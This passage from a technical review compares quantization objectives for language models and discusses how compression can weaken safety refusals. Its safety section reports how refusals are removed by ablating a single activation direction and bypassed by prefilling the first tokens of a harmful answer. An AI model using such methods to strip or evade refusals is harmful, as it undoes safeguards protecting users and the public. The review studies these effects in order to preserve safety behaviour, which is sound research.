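| Llama 3.1 8B (original: 69.82%) | 2 | 0.356 | 0.241 | 62.51% | 64.32% |
| | 3 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 69.29% | 69.31% |
| | 4 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 69.41% | 69.78% |
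| Llama 3.1 70B (original: 67.67%) | 2 | 0.497 | 0.335 | 65.45% | 66.19% |
| | 3 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 67.58% | 67.24% |
| | 4 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 67.58% | 67.73% |

YAQA lowered KL divergence by 32% to 45% in every row. It clearly improved accuracy at 2 bits, but at 3 and 4 bits accuracy was sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower. At those bit widths, the local method had already kept nearly all of the original accuracy, leaving little to recover.

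The gains were larger on a task that requires several steps of reasoning, where one changed token early in a written solution can make the rest of it wrong. Tseng and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on school math problems, of which the original model solved 84.3%. At 2 bits, the model solved 56.3% with local rounding and 66.1% with YAQA. At 4 bits, it solved 82.4% with local rounding and 83.8% with YAQA.

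YAQA's advantage over the local method shrinks when both also correct for errors from earlier layers. Tseng and colleagues tested a common procedure that adjusts the unquantized weights to compensate for layers already rounded. On Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bits, this reduced the local method's KL divergence from 0.356 to 0.185, below YAQA's 0.241 without the adjustment. YAQA with the adjustment reached 0.147. A local method can therefore gain a great deal from information about earlier layers alone, but information about later layers still helps.

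### Gradient descent on the model's output

YAQA estimates the curvature once, before it rounds anything. Zhang and colleagues argue in their REAL-Q paper that this estimate becomes less accurate as rounding proceeds, so their method recalculates the gradient along the way. For each transformer block, it first computes a matrix F that measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction of error in the block's output. It then quantizes the block with a version of GPTQ's update. After every 128 inputs, it runs calibration text through the partly quantized block, measures the output error e as eᵀFe, and takes one gradient step on the weights it has not yet rounded. The gradients pass through at most two blocks, which takes much less compute than running the whole model at each step.

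On Qwen3-0.6B, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of several local targets with the gradient of the true KL divergence. The gradient of GPTQ's target was almost perpendicular to the true one, so following it would barely change the KL divergence. The gradient of REAL-Q's target stayed aligned with the true one.

Even so, GPTQ removed most of the damage that plain rounding caused. On Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, KL divergence was 0.161 with plain rounding, 0.050 with GPTQ and 0.034 with REAL-Q. GPTQ achieved 88% of REAL-Q's reduction. On three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion weights, the share was 87%, 69% and 96%. For most of these models, then, weighing errors by their effect on the output refines a local method that already works fairly well.

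Using gradient descent to minimize the whole model's KL divergence directly, as DiscQuant does, can give worse results than local rounding. When Tseng and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to ordinary 4-bit integers, the KL divergence was 0.061 with DiscQuant, 0.038 with local rounding, and 0.028 with YAQA. A global target describes the goal better, but optimizing it may still produce a poor rounding.

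### Accuracy or sameness

Quantization-aware training continues to train the model with its weights rounded, usually on the original training objective, such as cross-entropy on example text. This objective takes the whole network into account, but it rewards good predictions whether or not they match the original model's.

NVIDIA researchers compared this target with KL divergence from the original model. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, trained 4-bit copies of Llama Nemotron Super V1, a model with 49 billion weights, on about 300 million tokens. They then tested the copies on text held out from training:

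| Copy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.408 | 0 |
| Trained on cross-entropy | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| Trained on KL divergence | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The KL divergence of the first 4-bit copy shows that its predictions have changed a great deal, even though it looks like a perfect replacement for the original by cross-entropy. Average cross-entropy can hide such changes because better predictions in some places offset worse ones elsewhere. Xin and colleagues describe training on cross-entropy as effectively an extra stage of post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

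The same gap between the measures appears in uncompressed models. Tseng and colleagues compared the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, both of which Meta trained from scratch. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text are 5.68 and 5.47, a difference of only 0.038 in cross-entropy, but the KL divergence between them is 0.197. That is about three times the divergence of the locally rounded 3-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

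An altered model can also score better than the original. Google's retrained 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B, which had low perplexity but high KL divergence, averaged 70.8% on five question-answering tasks, compared with 70.2% for the original. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 4-bit copies of Qwen3-4B made with GPTQ and REAL-Q both had slightly lower perplexity than the original, but their accuracy on ten tasks was about two points lower. Post-training does not aim for the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text, so a random change to the weights can lower perplexity, although it can only raise KL divergence from the original.

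A user may only want higher scores. An engineer who knows which tasks matter and can test them can reasonably aim for accuracy, and copying the original model exactly would also preserve its mistakes. Han's 4-bit embedders show that search quality can hold up even when the results change. Their average ranking scores changed by less than a point, although rounding replaced 13% to 22% of the top ten results in the four models that Han checked. About 98% of the documents that dropped out were irrelevant to the query. Han concludes that optimizing a model to preserve the whole ranking would put much of the effort into documents that do not affect search quality.

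The case for matching the original model is stronger when that model has abilities that the training text does not teach. Xin and colleagues tested AceReason Nemotron 7B, which learned much of its skill in math and programming through reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good answers to practice problems. They trained 4-bit copies on example solutions from an earlier stage of its training. The original model scored 63.5% on a 2025 math competition, and quantization without further training reduced this to 58.7%. Training on cross-entropy lowered the score to 46.1% because it moved the model back toward the older examples, while training on KL divergence with the same text raised it to 62.0%. On a vision-language model that had gone through only one stage of post-training, the two targets worked about equally well.

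The same could happen to refusals, which developers also often teach late in training. Retraining a copy on ordinary text for accuracy does nothing to preserve a refusal that never appears in that text. KL training offers more protection, since it can transfer behavior beyond its training examples. When Xin and colleagues trained AceReason on programming text alone, its math score recovered as fully as it did with both kinds of text. But math and programming draw on similar skills, and refusals may not carry over in the same way.

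An altered model can also lose a refusal while its average KL divergence from the original stays low. Suppose the original model gives a 99% probability to the first word of a refusal, and the altered model gives it 1% and puts the rest on the first word of a helpful answer. The KL divergence at that token is about 4.5. If one token in a thousand in the test text were like this, these tokens would add 0.0045 to the average, about a third of the average KL divergence for YAQA's 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Like local methods, YAQA and REAL-Q also depend on the text the engineer chooses. If that text contains no harmful requests, it provides little information about which errors affect refusals.

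## The view that safety behavior must be preserved and tested directly

Supporters of the third view don't trust a layer-output target or a KL target to preserve refusals. They argue that the first few tokens of a chat model's reply determine whether it refuses, and that this outcome depends heavily on one direction in activation space. On some prompts, the model is only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply. Calibration text also contains few or no harmful requests. If all of this is true, a small error in the wrong place can remove a refusal while barely changing any average.

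### How averaging hides a lost refusal

Suppose an engineer averages KL divergence over a test set in which 1 input in 1,000 is a harmful request. If rounding raises the divergence on those requests by 2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and doesn't affect the other inputs, the average rises by only 0.002 nats. But an increase of 2 nats can cut the probability of a refusal's first word from 99% to about 13%.

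On Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, switching from local rounding to YAQA lowered the average divergence by 0.006. A quantized model could make that gain and still appear to be an improvement even if its divergence on harmful requests rose by 0.002.

Testing only on harmful requests does not solve the problem if divergence is averaged over every token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 325-token refusal from Llama 2 7B Chat. If an altered model diverged by 4.5 nats at the first token, as in the earlier example, and matched the original on the rest, the average would be only 0.014 nats.

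Harmful requests are rare in calibration text by habit, not by necessity, since an engineer can add them.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, just before the reply begins. For each layer and token position, they then subtracted one mean activation from the other:

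r = mean over harmful instructions − mean over harmless instructions.

This gives many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals on 32 other harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, removing it had to change predictions on harmless instructions by less than 0.1 in KL divergence, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. To remove a direction, they scaled it to unit length, r̂, and subtracted each activation's component along it:

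x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂.

Option B did the same to the made-up network in the first section when it set the second coordinate to zero.

Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 95% of harmful requests normally, but only 1% after Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token. Its cross-entropy on web text rose only from 2.348 to 2.362, and in six of the 13 models cross-entropy fell slightly. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.8% to 65.0%. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which every model's score dropped, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

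Removing r̂ from everything each weight matrix writes to the residual stream makes the same edit permanent. If r̂ held an average share of a matrix's squared weights in a 4,096-dimensional stream, the relative weight error would be 1/√4,096, or 1.6%. The 2-bit embedders Han tested had errors above 31%.

These results show that a model could lose refusal completely with little change in perplexity or most benchmark scores, but not that compression tends to cause this loss. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction deliberately, whereas rounding errors are spread over thousands of directions, and only a small part of them would normally fall along that one.

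### Evidence that refusal is more distributed

Later work complicates the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes findings that families of directions can control refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect.

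The clearest exception is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing the direction found at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Removing a direction averaged over the model's reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found something similar in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They identified the 30 components with the most influence on refusal and deleted half the weights in each. The model then refused 32.5% of harmful requests, down from 39.0%. When they did the same to 30 random components instead, it refused 32.6%.

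If refusal is spread across several directions, a random error is less likely to remove all of it at once. This is still compatible with the third view, which depends on refusal making up a small share of what the fitting target measures, because several directions out of thousands are a small share. The evidence that refusal is spread out is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to protect refusals, or screen for their loss, by monitoring a single direction.

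### A decision in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base model, which has had no safety training, and 68.6% of its replies were harmful. When they forced each reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%.

Conversely, the chat model gave almost no harmful replies on its own, but when Qi and colleagues started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. They also found that most of the KL divergence between the chat and base models along harmful answers was in the first few tokens.

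*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that the gradients from safety training mainly change the first tokens of a reply. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict how it continues, so training has little to correct at later tokens.

How shallow a model's refusals are depends on how developers train it. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The five-token attack then succeeded in 2.8% of cases instead of 42.1%, while the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large divergence from the base model throughout the reply. Still, *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes shallow alignment as the known state of current models. Whether a reasoning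 model refuses may also be determined before the visible reply begins, which is why *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes refusal directions from the reasoning as well as from the end of the prompt.

If the first tokens matter most, a fitting target can give them more weight. Qi and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to summarize conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the training data was harmless. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, strong on the first five tokens and weak afterward, kept the rate to 3.2%, and the summaries scored 50.1 instead of 51.7. This is close to the second view's method because it matches the original model's output, but it concentrates on the tokens that decide refusals.

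### Thin margins

Arditi and colleagues estimate how firmly a model refuses by taking p, the total probability of the tokens that usually begin its refusals, and converting it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A prompt with log-odds of 5 has a refusal probability of 99.3%, while one with log-odds of 0.5 has a probability of 62%. Suppose rounding lowers both log-odds by 1. The first probability is still 98.2%, but the second falls to 38%. If the only alternative to refusing is a token that begins a helpful answer, a model that always picks the likelier token now complies with the second request, even though the KL divergence at that position is only 0.12.

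Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured how Llama 3 8B Instruct responded to harmful requests after rounding or random noise. A classifier judged which replies were harmful:

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 10.7% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.03 | 21.0% |
| Mild noise added to weights | 10.43 | 14.7% |
| Strong noise added to weights | 20.75 | 16.7% |

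Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity less than adding mild noise did, but it led to more harmful replies. Rounding also did worse than mild noise on two other measures of harmful compliance, though strong noise did worse than rounding on both. Perplexity is therefore an unreliable guide to which change weakens refusals most.

Some refusals disappeared while most survived, which is consistent with thin margins. This evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not measure the margin on each prompt.

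Changing a tiny fraction of a network's weights can also have a large effect on its safety behavior, if they are the right weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers and set 0.0005% to 0.001% of all its weights to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Harmful compliance under jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's refusals) fell sharply, while most benchmark scores barely changed. Zeroing random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

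### Adding a safety term to quantization

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, try to build safety into the quantization target. Their loss pulls the quantized model toward the chat model and pushes it away from the base model:

L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_Q) over S_top − α × KL(p_base ‖ p_Q) over S_diff.

Here p_Q is the quantized model's probability distribution. S_top contains the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model, and S_diff contains the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. Within each set, the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The constant α, set to 0.75, controls the strength of the push.

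Wee and colleagues use the loss to learn rotations and rescalings that leave the full-precision model's output unchanged but make its layers easier to round. GPTQ then rounds them. They compared several targets within this procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, storing both weights and activations in 4 bits. They measured safety with SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions.

| Target | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
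|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, not quantized | 7.23 | 68.25% | 62.6% |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
| KL divergence | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| KL divergence, top 500 tokens | 8.29 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

The contrastive loss recovered a little over half of the 5.4 points that the squared-error target lost on SafetyBench. Adding the push to the same procedure helped less on other models, with gains of 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 for Qwen2 7B. Both also lost some accuracy on general tasks. Wee and colleagues chose α and the number of tokens using SafetyBench scores for Llama 3.1 8B, so the result for that model may be somewhat optimistic. Scores also changed unevenly with α, from 58.7% at 0.2 to 58.1% at 0.5 and 60.1% at 0.75.

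SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure refusal directly. A model can choose the safe answer and still comply with a harmful request, although Wee and colleagues argue that SafetyBench scores track the safety of written replies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the multiple-choice format suppresses refusals. Wee and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on Qwen2 7B, and their method did best there too.

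The push can go too far. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.6, the chat model gives it 0.1, and the quantized model gives it q. Ignoring the restriction to 500 tokens, the part of the loss that depends on q is

−0.1 log q + 0.75 × 0.6 log q = 0.35 log q,

which falls without limit as q approaches zero. Wee and colleagues state that a full-vocabulary version of the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but this example shows that it is not. In their own test of that version, with α at 1, perplexity rose to 69,031. Restricting the push to S_diff kept it at 8.43.

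The method takes about 26 minutes of computing time instead of 22 for Llama 2 7B, but it requires the base model, which developers do not always release. The calibration data was 128 samples of Wikipedia text, so the loss never used a harmful request. Wee and colleagues did not test whether plain KL divergence would do as well if the sample included harmful requests. That comparison would best separate the second view from the third.

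### Repairing the copy or strengthening the original

*Q-resafe* (2025) repairs a model after quantization. It needs a dataset of prompts x, each with a preferred reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻. It then minimizes the average of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π₀ is the quantized model before the repair, π is the model during the repair, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the safe reply gains probability relative to the unsafe one. To limit side effects, the method changes only the weights it identifies as critical for safety, and it stores the changes at the same low precision as the rest of the model. Wee and colleagues object that it needs specially prepared data and works only when the activations are not quantized.

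Liu and colleagues instead strengthen the model before anyone compresses it. They first give it 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then nudge the weights in a random direction v, measure the safety loss f on both sides, and estimate a gradient:

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v.

Here θ stands for the weights and β for the size of the nudge. Following g lowers the average loss in a small region around the weights, so a later rounding error should do less harm. These updates change only the layers where noise or rounding weakens safety most.

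Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. With 4-bit weights, it cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's rate of harmful replies from 21.0% to 9.0%, and adding the random nudges did not change the rate. With 4-bit activations as well, safety training cut the rate from 25.7% to 14.7%, and the nudges lowered it further to 12.3%. Choosing which layers to nudge did not always help. With 4-bit weights, nudging all of them lowered the rate to 6.7%. The nudges added 152 seconds to 1,147 seconds of training. The larger drawback was the loss of quality from safety training, which raised the full-precision model's perplexity from 8.28 to 9.41.

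### Behaviors that nobody thought to include

The main objection to these methods is that they protect only what someone chose to include. *Q-resafe* depends on its pairs of replies, and Liu and colleagues' method depends on its safety dataset. Wee and colleagues cite a study in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the information that earlier training had made them forget. A dataset of refusals could easily miss such a failure. The contrastive loss needs no list of harms, but it can act only on differences between the chat and base models that appear in the calibration text.

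Protection may still extend beyond the listed cases. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights they had identified using only malware requests, the models also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. This suggests that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights, though it does not show that refusals do. The altered models also refused ordinary questions about financial advice more often. An engineer who tests only whether a model still refuses harmful requests would count those models as a success.

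## Do errors cancel or build up as they pass through the layers?

Errors both build up and cancel. Each block in an altered network passes on the error it inherits and adds some of its own. In trained networks the additions partly cancel the inherited error, which helps explain why layerwise compression works as well as it does. Several methods make each layer correct the errors of earlier ones, which usually helps but can also make the network worse.

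### How the squared error changes from block to block

Let e(ℓ) be the hidden error after block ℓ, and let n(ℓ) be the new error, the difference between what the altered block and the original block add to the residual stream. Then e(ℓ) = e(ℓ−1) + n(ℓ), and squaring the lengths gives

‖e(ℓ)‖² = ‖e(ℓ−1)‖² + ‖n(ℓ)‖² + 2⟨e(ℓ−1), n(ℓ)⟩.

The last term is twice the inner product of the inherited and new errors. It is positive when the two errors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles.

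Suppose each of 64 blocks adds an error of length 1. If all the errors point the same way, the final error has length 64. If each is at right angles to the total so far, the squared lengths add up and the final error has length √64 = 8. Unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles, so the natural guess for unrelated errors is a final length of about 8.

Even a slightly negative cosine between the inherited error and the new one can stop the error from growing. If the inherited error has length 5 and the new one has length 1, a cosine of −0.1 gives a squared length of 25 + 1 − 1 = 25, so the combined error still has length 5. The equation holds for any kind of alteration, including replacing several layers' activations with SAE reconstructions at once.

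### Trained blocks oppose the error they inherit

Chen and colleagues measured these terms in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks. They wanted to explain why plain rounding to 4 bits left 5.5 times as much hidden error in the untrained copy as in the trained one. In the untrained copy, the inner-product term never exceeded 0.16% of the squared new error, so the errors added up as if unrelated. In the trained copy, this term canceled 50.2% of the squared new error over the first 48 blocks.

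To test whether the opposition causes the slower growth, Chen and colleagues removed it from blocks 17 to 48. They rotated each new error to be perpendicular to the inherited one, without changing its length. The final error, relative to the size of the hidden state, rose 2.94-fold. When they instead reversed every new error that opposed the inherited one, the final relative error rose 8.41-fold. KL divergence from the original model also rose sharply in both cases.

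A block's new error comes from its own rounded weights and from its response to the changed input it receives from earlier blocks. The two contributions were similar in size, but the response to the changed input supplied 99.9% of the opposition to the inherited error. The error from the rounded weights had no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. The pattern was similar in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with plain rounding, GPTQ and another calibrated method.

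The cancellation therefore comes from the trained network, not from the local objective. In checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Pythia models, it is almost absent at the start of pretraining and emerges as training continues. This supports the first view's conclusion that small layer errors often do little harm. It is still unknown why training produces the cancellation.

The protection varies with token position and type of text. The averages leave out 0.28% of token positions, where the hidden states of the two models differ in length by more than half at some depth. Across several models, opposition cancels about 50% of the added relative error when these positions are excluded and about 30% when they are included. Error also grows faster in the late blocks on math text than on web text. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the protection extends to harmful requests.

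### From hidden error to predicted tokens

The error that reaches the end of Qwen3-32B mostly rotates the final state, by about 12.5 degrees on average. A token's score depends on the angle between this state and the token's vector in the unembedding matrix, and that angle changes by only about 0.16 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation moves the state almost entirely at right angles to any one token's vector. The highest scores also change the least in relative terms.

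Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points, but the most likely next token changed at 8.3% of positions in math text, 10.7% in web text and 12.7% in Wikipedia text. These results are compatible because the top token changes only when the shift in relative scores exceeds its lead, so many of the changes probably occurred where the top two tokens already had similar scores.

A refusal with a thin margin is such a case. Chen and colleagues compared single predictions after identical text, so their results don't show how far two replies diverge once one token differs.

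### Pruning errors that later layers absorb

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in pruning research. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, they added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and tracked it through the rest of the network. They set the noise to 1% of the size of the hidden state to match the error from actual pruning. Later layers usually amplified noise added early in the network, but the relative error from noise added in the middle or late layers shrank with depth.

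The relative error could shrink partly because the hidden state grows, since an error of fixed length is a smaller share of a longer vector. That can't be the whole explanation, because the states grew just as much when Jing and colleagues added noise of 0.01% to the same network, yet that noise grew with depth wherever they added it. They suggest that larger errors trigger nonlinear steps, such as normalization and the softmax, that pull the state back toward its usual path.

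If Jing and colleagues are right, formulas that assume a very small error, such as the Jacobian rule and the second-order expansion behind YAQA, may misjudge the errors that compression produces. But they used 16-bit arithmetic, which can round a number by up to about 0.05%, so some of the growth in the smaller noise may come from rounding. They argue that the smooth transition between the two regimes rules this out, but it doesn't fully, because a fixed amount of rounding noise would also matter less as the added noise increased.

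Jing and colleagues then used the measurements to decide how many weights to delete from each layer, deleting more from layers whose errors the network absorbs and fewer from the others. With 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights deleted, this lowered perplexity from 30.6 to 23.2 under one pruning method. Shifting deletions between layers at random raised perplexity to 36.7.

The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On LLaMA-2-13B, the same adjustment left perplexity almost unchanged at 16.7 but cut average accuracy from 47.4% to 39.2%. The researchers also chose the adjustment's strength using perplexity on Wikipedia text, the same measure they report, so the perplexity gains may be somewhat overstated.

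### Making each layer correct what it inherits

GPTQ fits each layer to X′W, its output on drifted inputs, which already contains the inherited error. QEP, GPTAQ, Qronos and CoreQ aim partly or fully at the original output, XW. Before rounding, the weights that best reach this target are

W* = W + (X′ᵀX′)⁻¹ X′ᵀ(X − X′)W.

The added term is a least-squares fit to the inherited mismatch, (X − X′)W. It removes only the part of the mismatch that a change in this layer's weights can produce.

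If a layer that writes to the residual stream reproduced its original output exactly, it would add no new error, but the error from earlier layers would pass to the next block unchanged. To shrink that error, the layer's output would have to differ from the original in a direction that opposes it.

The four methods apply the correction in different ways. QEP (quantization error propagation) adds a fraction of it, one half by default, to the weights before rounding. GPTAQ builds the full correction into GPTQ's update. *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-Based LLM Quantization* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that after its first step GPTAQ computes its target from weights it has already adjusted, so the target drifts from the original output. The paper adds a term that restores the original output as the target.

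Qronos rounds the first weight and then refits all the others to the original output. Zhang, Colbert and colleagues prove in *Qronos* (2025) that updates like GPTQ's are enough after that, so the compute-heavy comparison with the original inputs happens only once. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) splits the layer's remaining error into the mismatch that refitting could not remove and the accumulated effects of rounding.

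At 2 bits, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 10.4 with GPTQ, 9.6 with GPTAQ and 9.3 with Qronos, compared with 5.9 for the original. Average accuracy was 55.2%, 54.8% and 55.8%, far below the original's 74.4%. Correcting inherited error, as GPTAQ and Qronos do, lowered perplexity but recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### How much to correct

The correction is an estimate from a limited calibration sample, so applying all of it can fit accidents of that sample. Cha, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoreQ*, prove that under simplifying assumptions the best fraction to apply is

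α = μ² / (μ² + σ²),

where μ² is the size of the ideal correction and σ² is the error in estimating it. An engineer can't observe either quantity. CoreQ therefore replaces μ² with the squared size of the part of the mismatch that the layer can remove, and σ² with that of the part it can't. This substitute is a heuristic, because a mismatch that the layer can't remove is not the same as an estimation error. It does give each layer its own fraction without a search.

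Cha and colleagues tested 3-bit copies of Llama 3 8B over five random seeds. The original model has a perplexity of 6.1 on Wikipedia text. GPTQ averaged 24.8 and CoreQ 16.5. GPTAQ, which applies the full correction, averaged 33.5 with a standard deviation of 12.4, so it was unreliable here. Without any correction, CoreQ's rounding procedure scored 24.7, which suggests that CoreQ's gain came from the correction and not from better rounding. With finer rounding scales, one for every 128 weights, the differences were smaller: 9.9 for GPTQ, 9.1 for GPTAQ and 8.4 for CoreQ.

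QEP's results also favor partial correction. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) reviews QEP's published figures, in which the method lowered perplexity in 53 of 60 comparisons. The seven failures were all at 2 bits, in models whose perplexity was above 1,000 with or without QEP. On Llama 2 7B at 3 bits, perplexity was 10.9 with GPTQ alone, 7.9 with half the correction and 8.2 with the full correction.

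### A correction that makes the output worse

QEP came with a theorem that correction never increases an upper bound on the network's output error, whatever the rounding errors. Guo disproves the theorem with a two-weight network.

Suppose a network has two linear layers with one weight each, both weights are 1, and the input is 1, so the output is 1. Rounding changes the weights to 1.1 and 0.9. These errors almost cancel, and the output is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A method that corrects inherited error would first move the second weight to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, which brings the output back to 1. If rounding then lowers this weight by the same 0.1, the output is 1.1 × 0.809 ≈ 0.89. The corrected weight was a better local match before rounding, but the final output error is 0.11 instead of 0.01.

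The result depends on the signs of the rounding errors. If rounding had raised the second weight by 0.1, the output would have been 1.21 without correction and 1.11 with it. When each weight is equally likely to move up or down by 0.1, the average squared error is 0.0201 without correction and 0.0101 with it.

Real rounding picks the nearest allowed value, so its error changes when the target changes. Correction can still make the result worse. In another of Guo's examples, three weights of 1.4, 2 and 0.72 produce an output of 2.016, and the allowed values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Rounding each weight separately gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, which is off by only 0.016.

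With correction, the second layer must compensate for the first weight being rounded from 1.4 to 1, so its target rises to 2.8 and rounds to 3. The third target is then 0.672, which rounds to 1, and the output is 3. The second layer's output is closer to the original's than it would have been with a weight of 2, but the third layer's grid is too coarse to represent 0.672, the weight needed to match the original network's output.

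### When correction is sure to help

Guo proves that correction can't increase the average squared output error of a linear network of any depth, under certain conditions. Each layer's rounding error must average to zero whatever happened in earlier layers, and its variance must follow the same rule with and without correction. The engineer must also fix the correction strengths, between 0 and 1, in advance. Subtractive dither, for example, which adds a random offset before rounding and subtracts it afterward, meets the conditions on rounding if no weight falls outside the grid. Ordinary rounding to the nearest value does not meet them in general.

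In one class of random linear networks with fine rounding, full correction leaves little more than the last layer's rounding error, so the average squared error falls by a factor close to the number of layers.

The guarantee fails once the network contains ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In Guo's simplest counterexample, the unit's original input is −0.25, so its output should be zero. When rounding makes the first layer's output too large, the uncorrected second layer pushes the unit's input further below zero. Correction brings the average input back to −0.25, where rounding noise can more easily lift it above zero. Averaged over all possible rounding errors, correction raises the squared output error from 0.0056 to 0.0082.

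Correction can also fail when every unit stays on or off as in the original. The same weights apply to all the calibration samples, so the fit trades errors on some samples against errors on others. It can reduce a unit's error on samples where the unit is off, which has no effect on the output, and increase the error on samples where the unit is on.

### Tests on trained language models

Language models are not linear, so Guo checked two small ones, SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-160M, for the kind of cancellation seen in the two-weight example. Correction at half strength increases the error when the overlap between the new and inherited errors exceeds 0.75 times the squared size of the correctable inherited error. The measured overlap never exceeded 0.07 times that squared size. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the error from rounding a block's own weights is almost unrelated to the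 error it inherits.

In these models, a half-strength correction reduced the error in every affected weight matrix on the calibration text, but on other text it increased the error in up to 12 of Pythia's 48 matrices.

Guo then rounded Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B to 4 bits and compared ways of setting the correction strength. One used half strength everywhere. Others chose a strength of 0, one half or 1 for each group of matrices, based on either the group's own output error or the whole network's loss on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows perplexity, averaged over three samples of calibration text. The novel is *Pride and Prejudice*.

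| Model | Test text | No correction | Half strength | Chosen by local error | Chosen by whole-network loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 12.64 | 12.32 | 12.12 | 11.97 |
| | Novel | 12.88 | 12.62 | 12.67 | 12.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia | 8.26 | 8.03 | 8.02 | 8.08 |
| | Novel | 5.79 | 5.63 | 5.59 | 5.77 |

Applying the correction at half strength worked better than no correction for every model, text and calibration sample. The more elaborate rules did not reliably improve on it. Of these rules, choosing by whole-network loss worked best on Qwen3-8B, but on Llama 3 8B it did worse than choosing by local error in all six comparisons.

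This is hard to reconcile with the second view, because whole-network loss is closer to what the engineer wants to measure. In a follow-up on Llama 3 8B, the whole-network rule had the lower loss on the text used to choose the strengths, by 0.021 per token, but the higher loss on new text, by 0.007 on Wikipedia and 0.075 on the novel. Using eight times as much text to choose the strengths reduced these last two gaps to about 0.003 and 0.030.

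A global measure can thus overfit its sample, just as a local one can, and the loss was largest on the text least like that sample. Guo did not test harmful requests, which probably differ from Wikipedia articles even more than a novel does.

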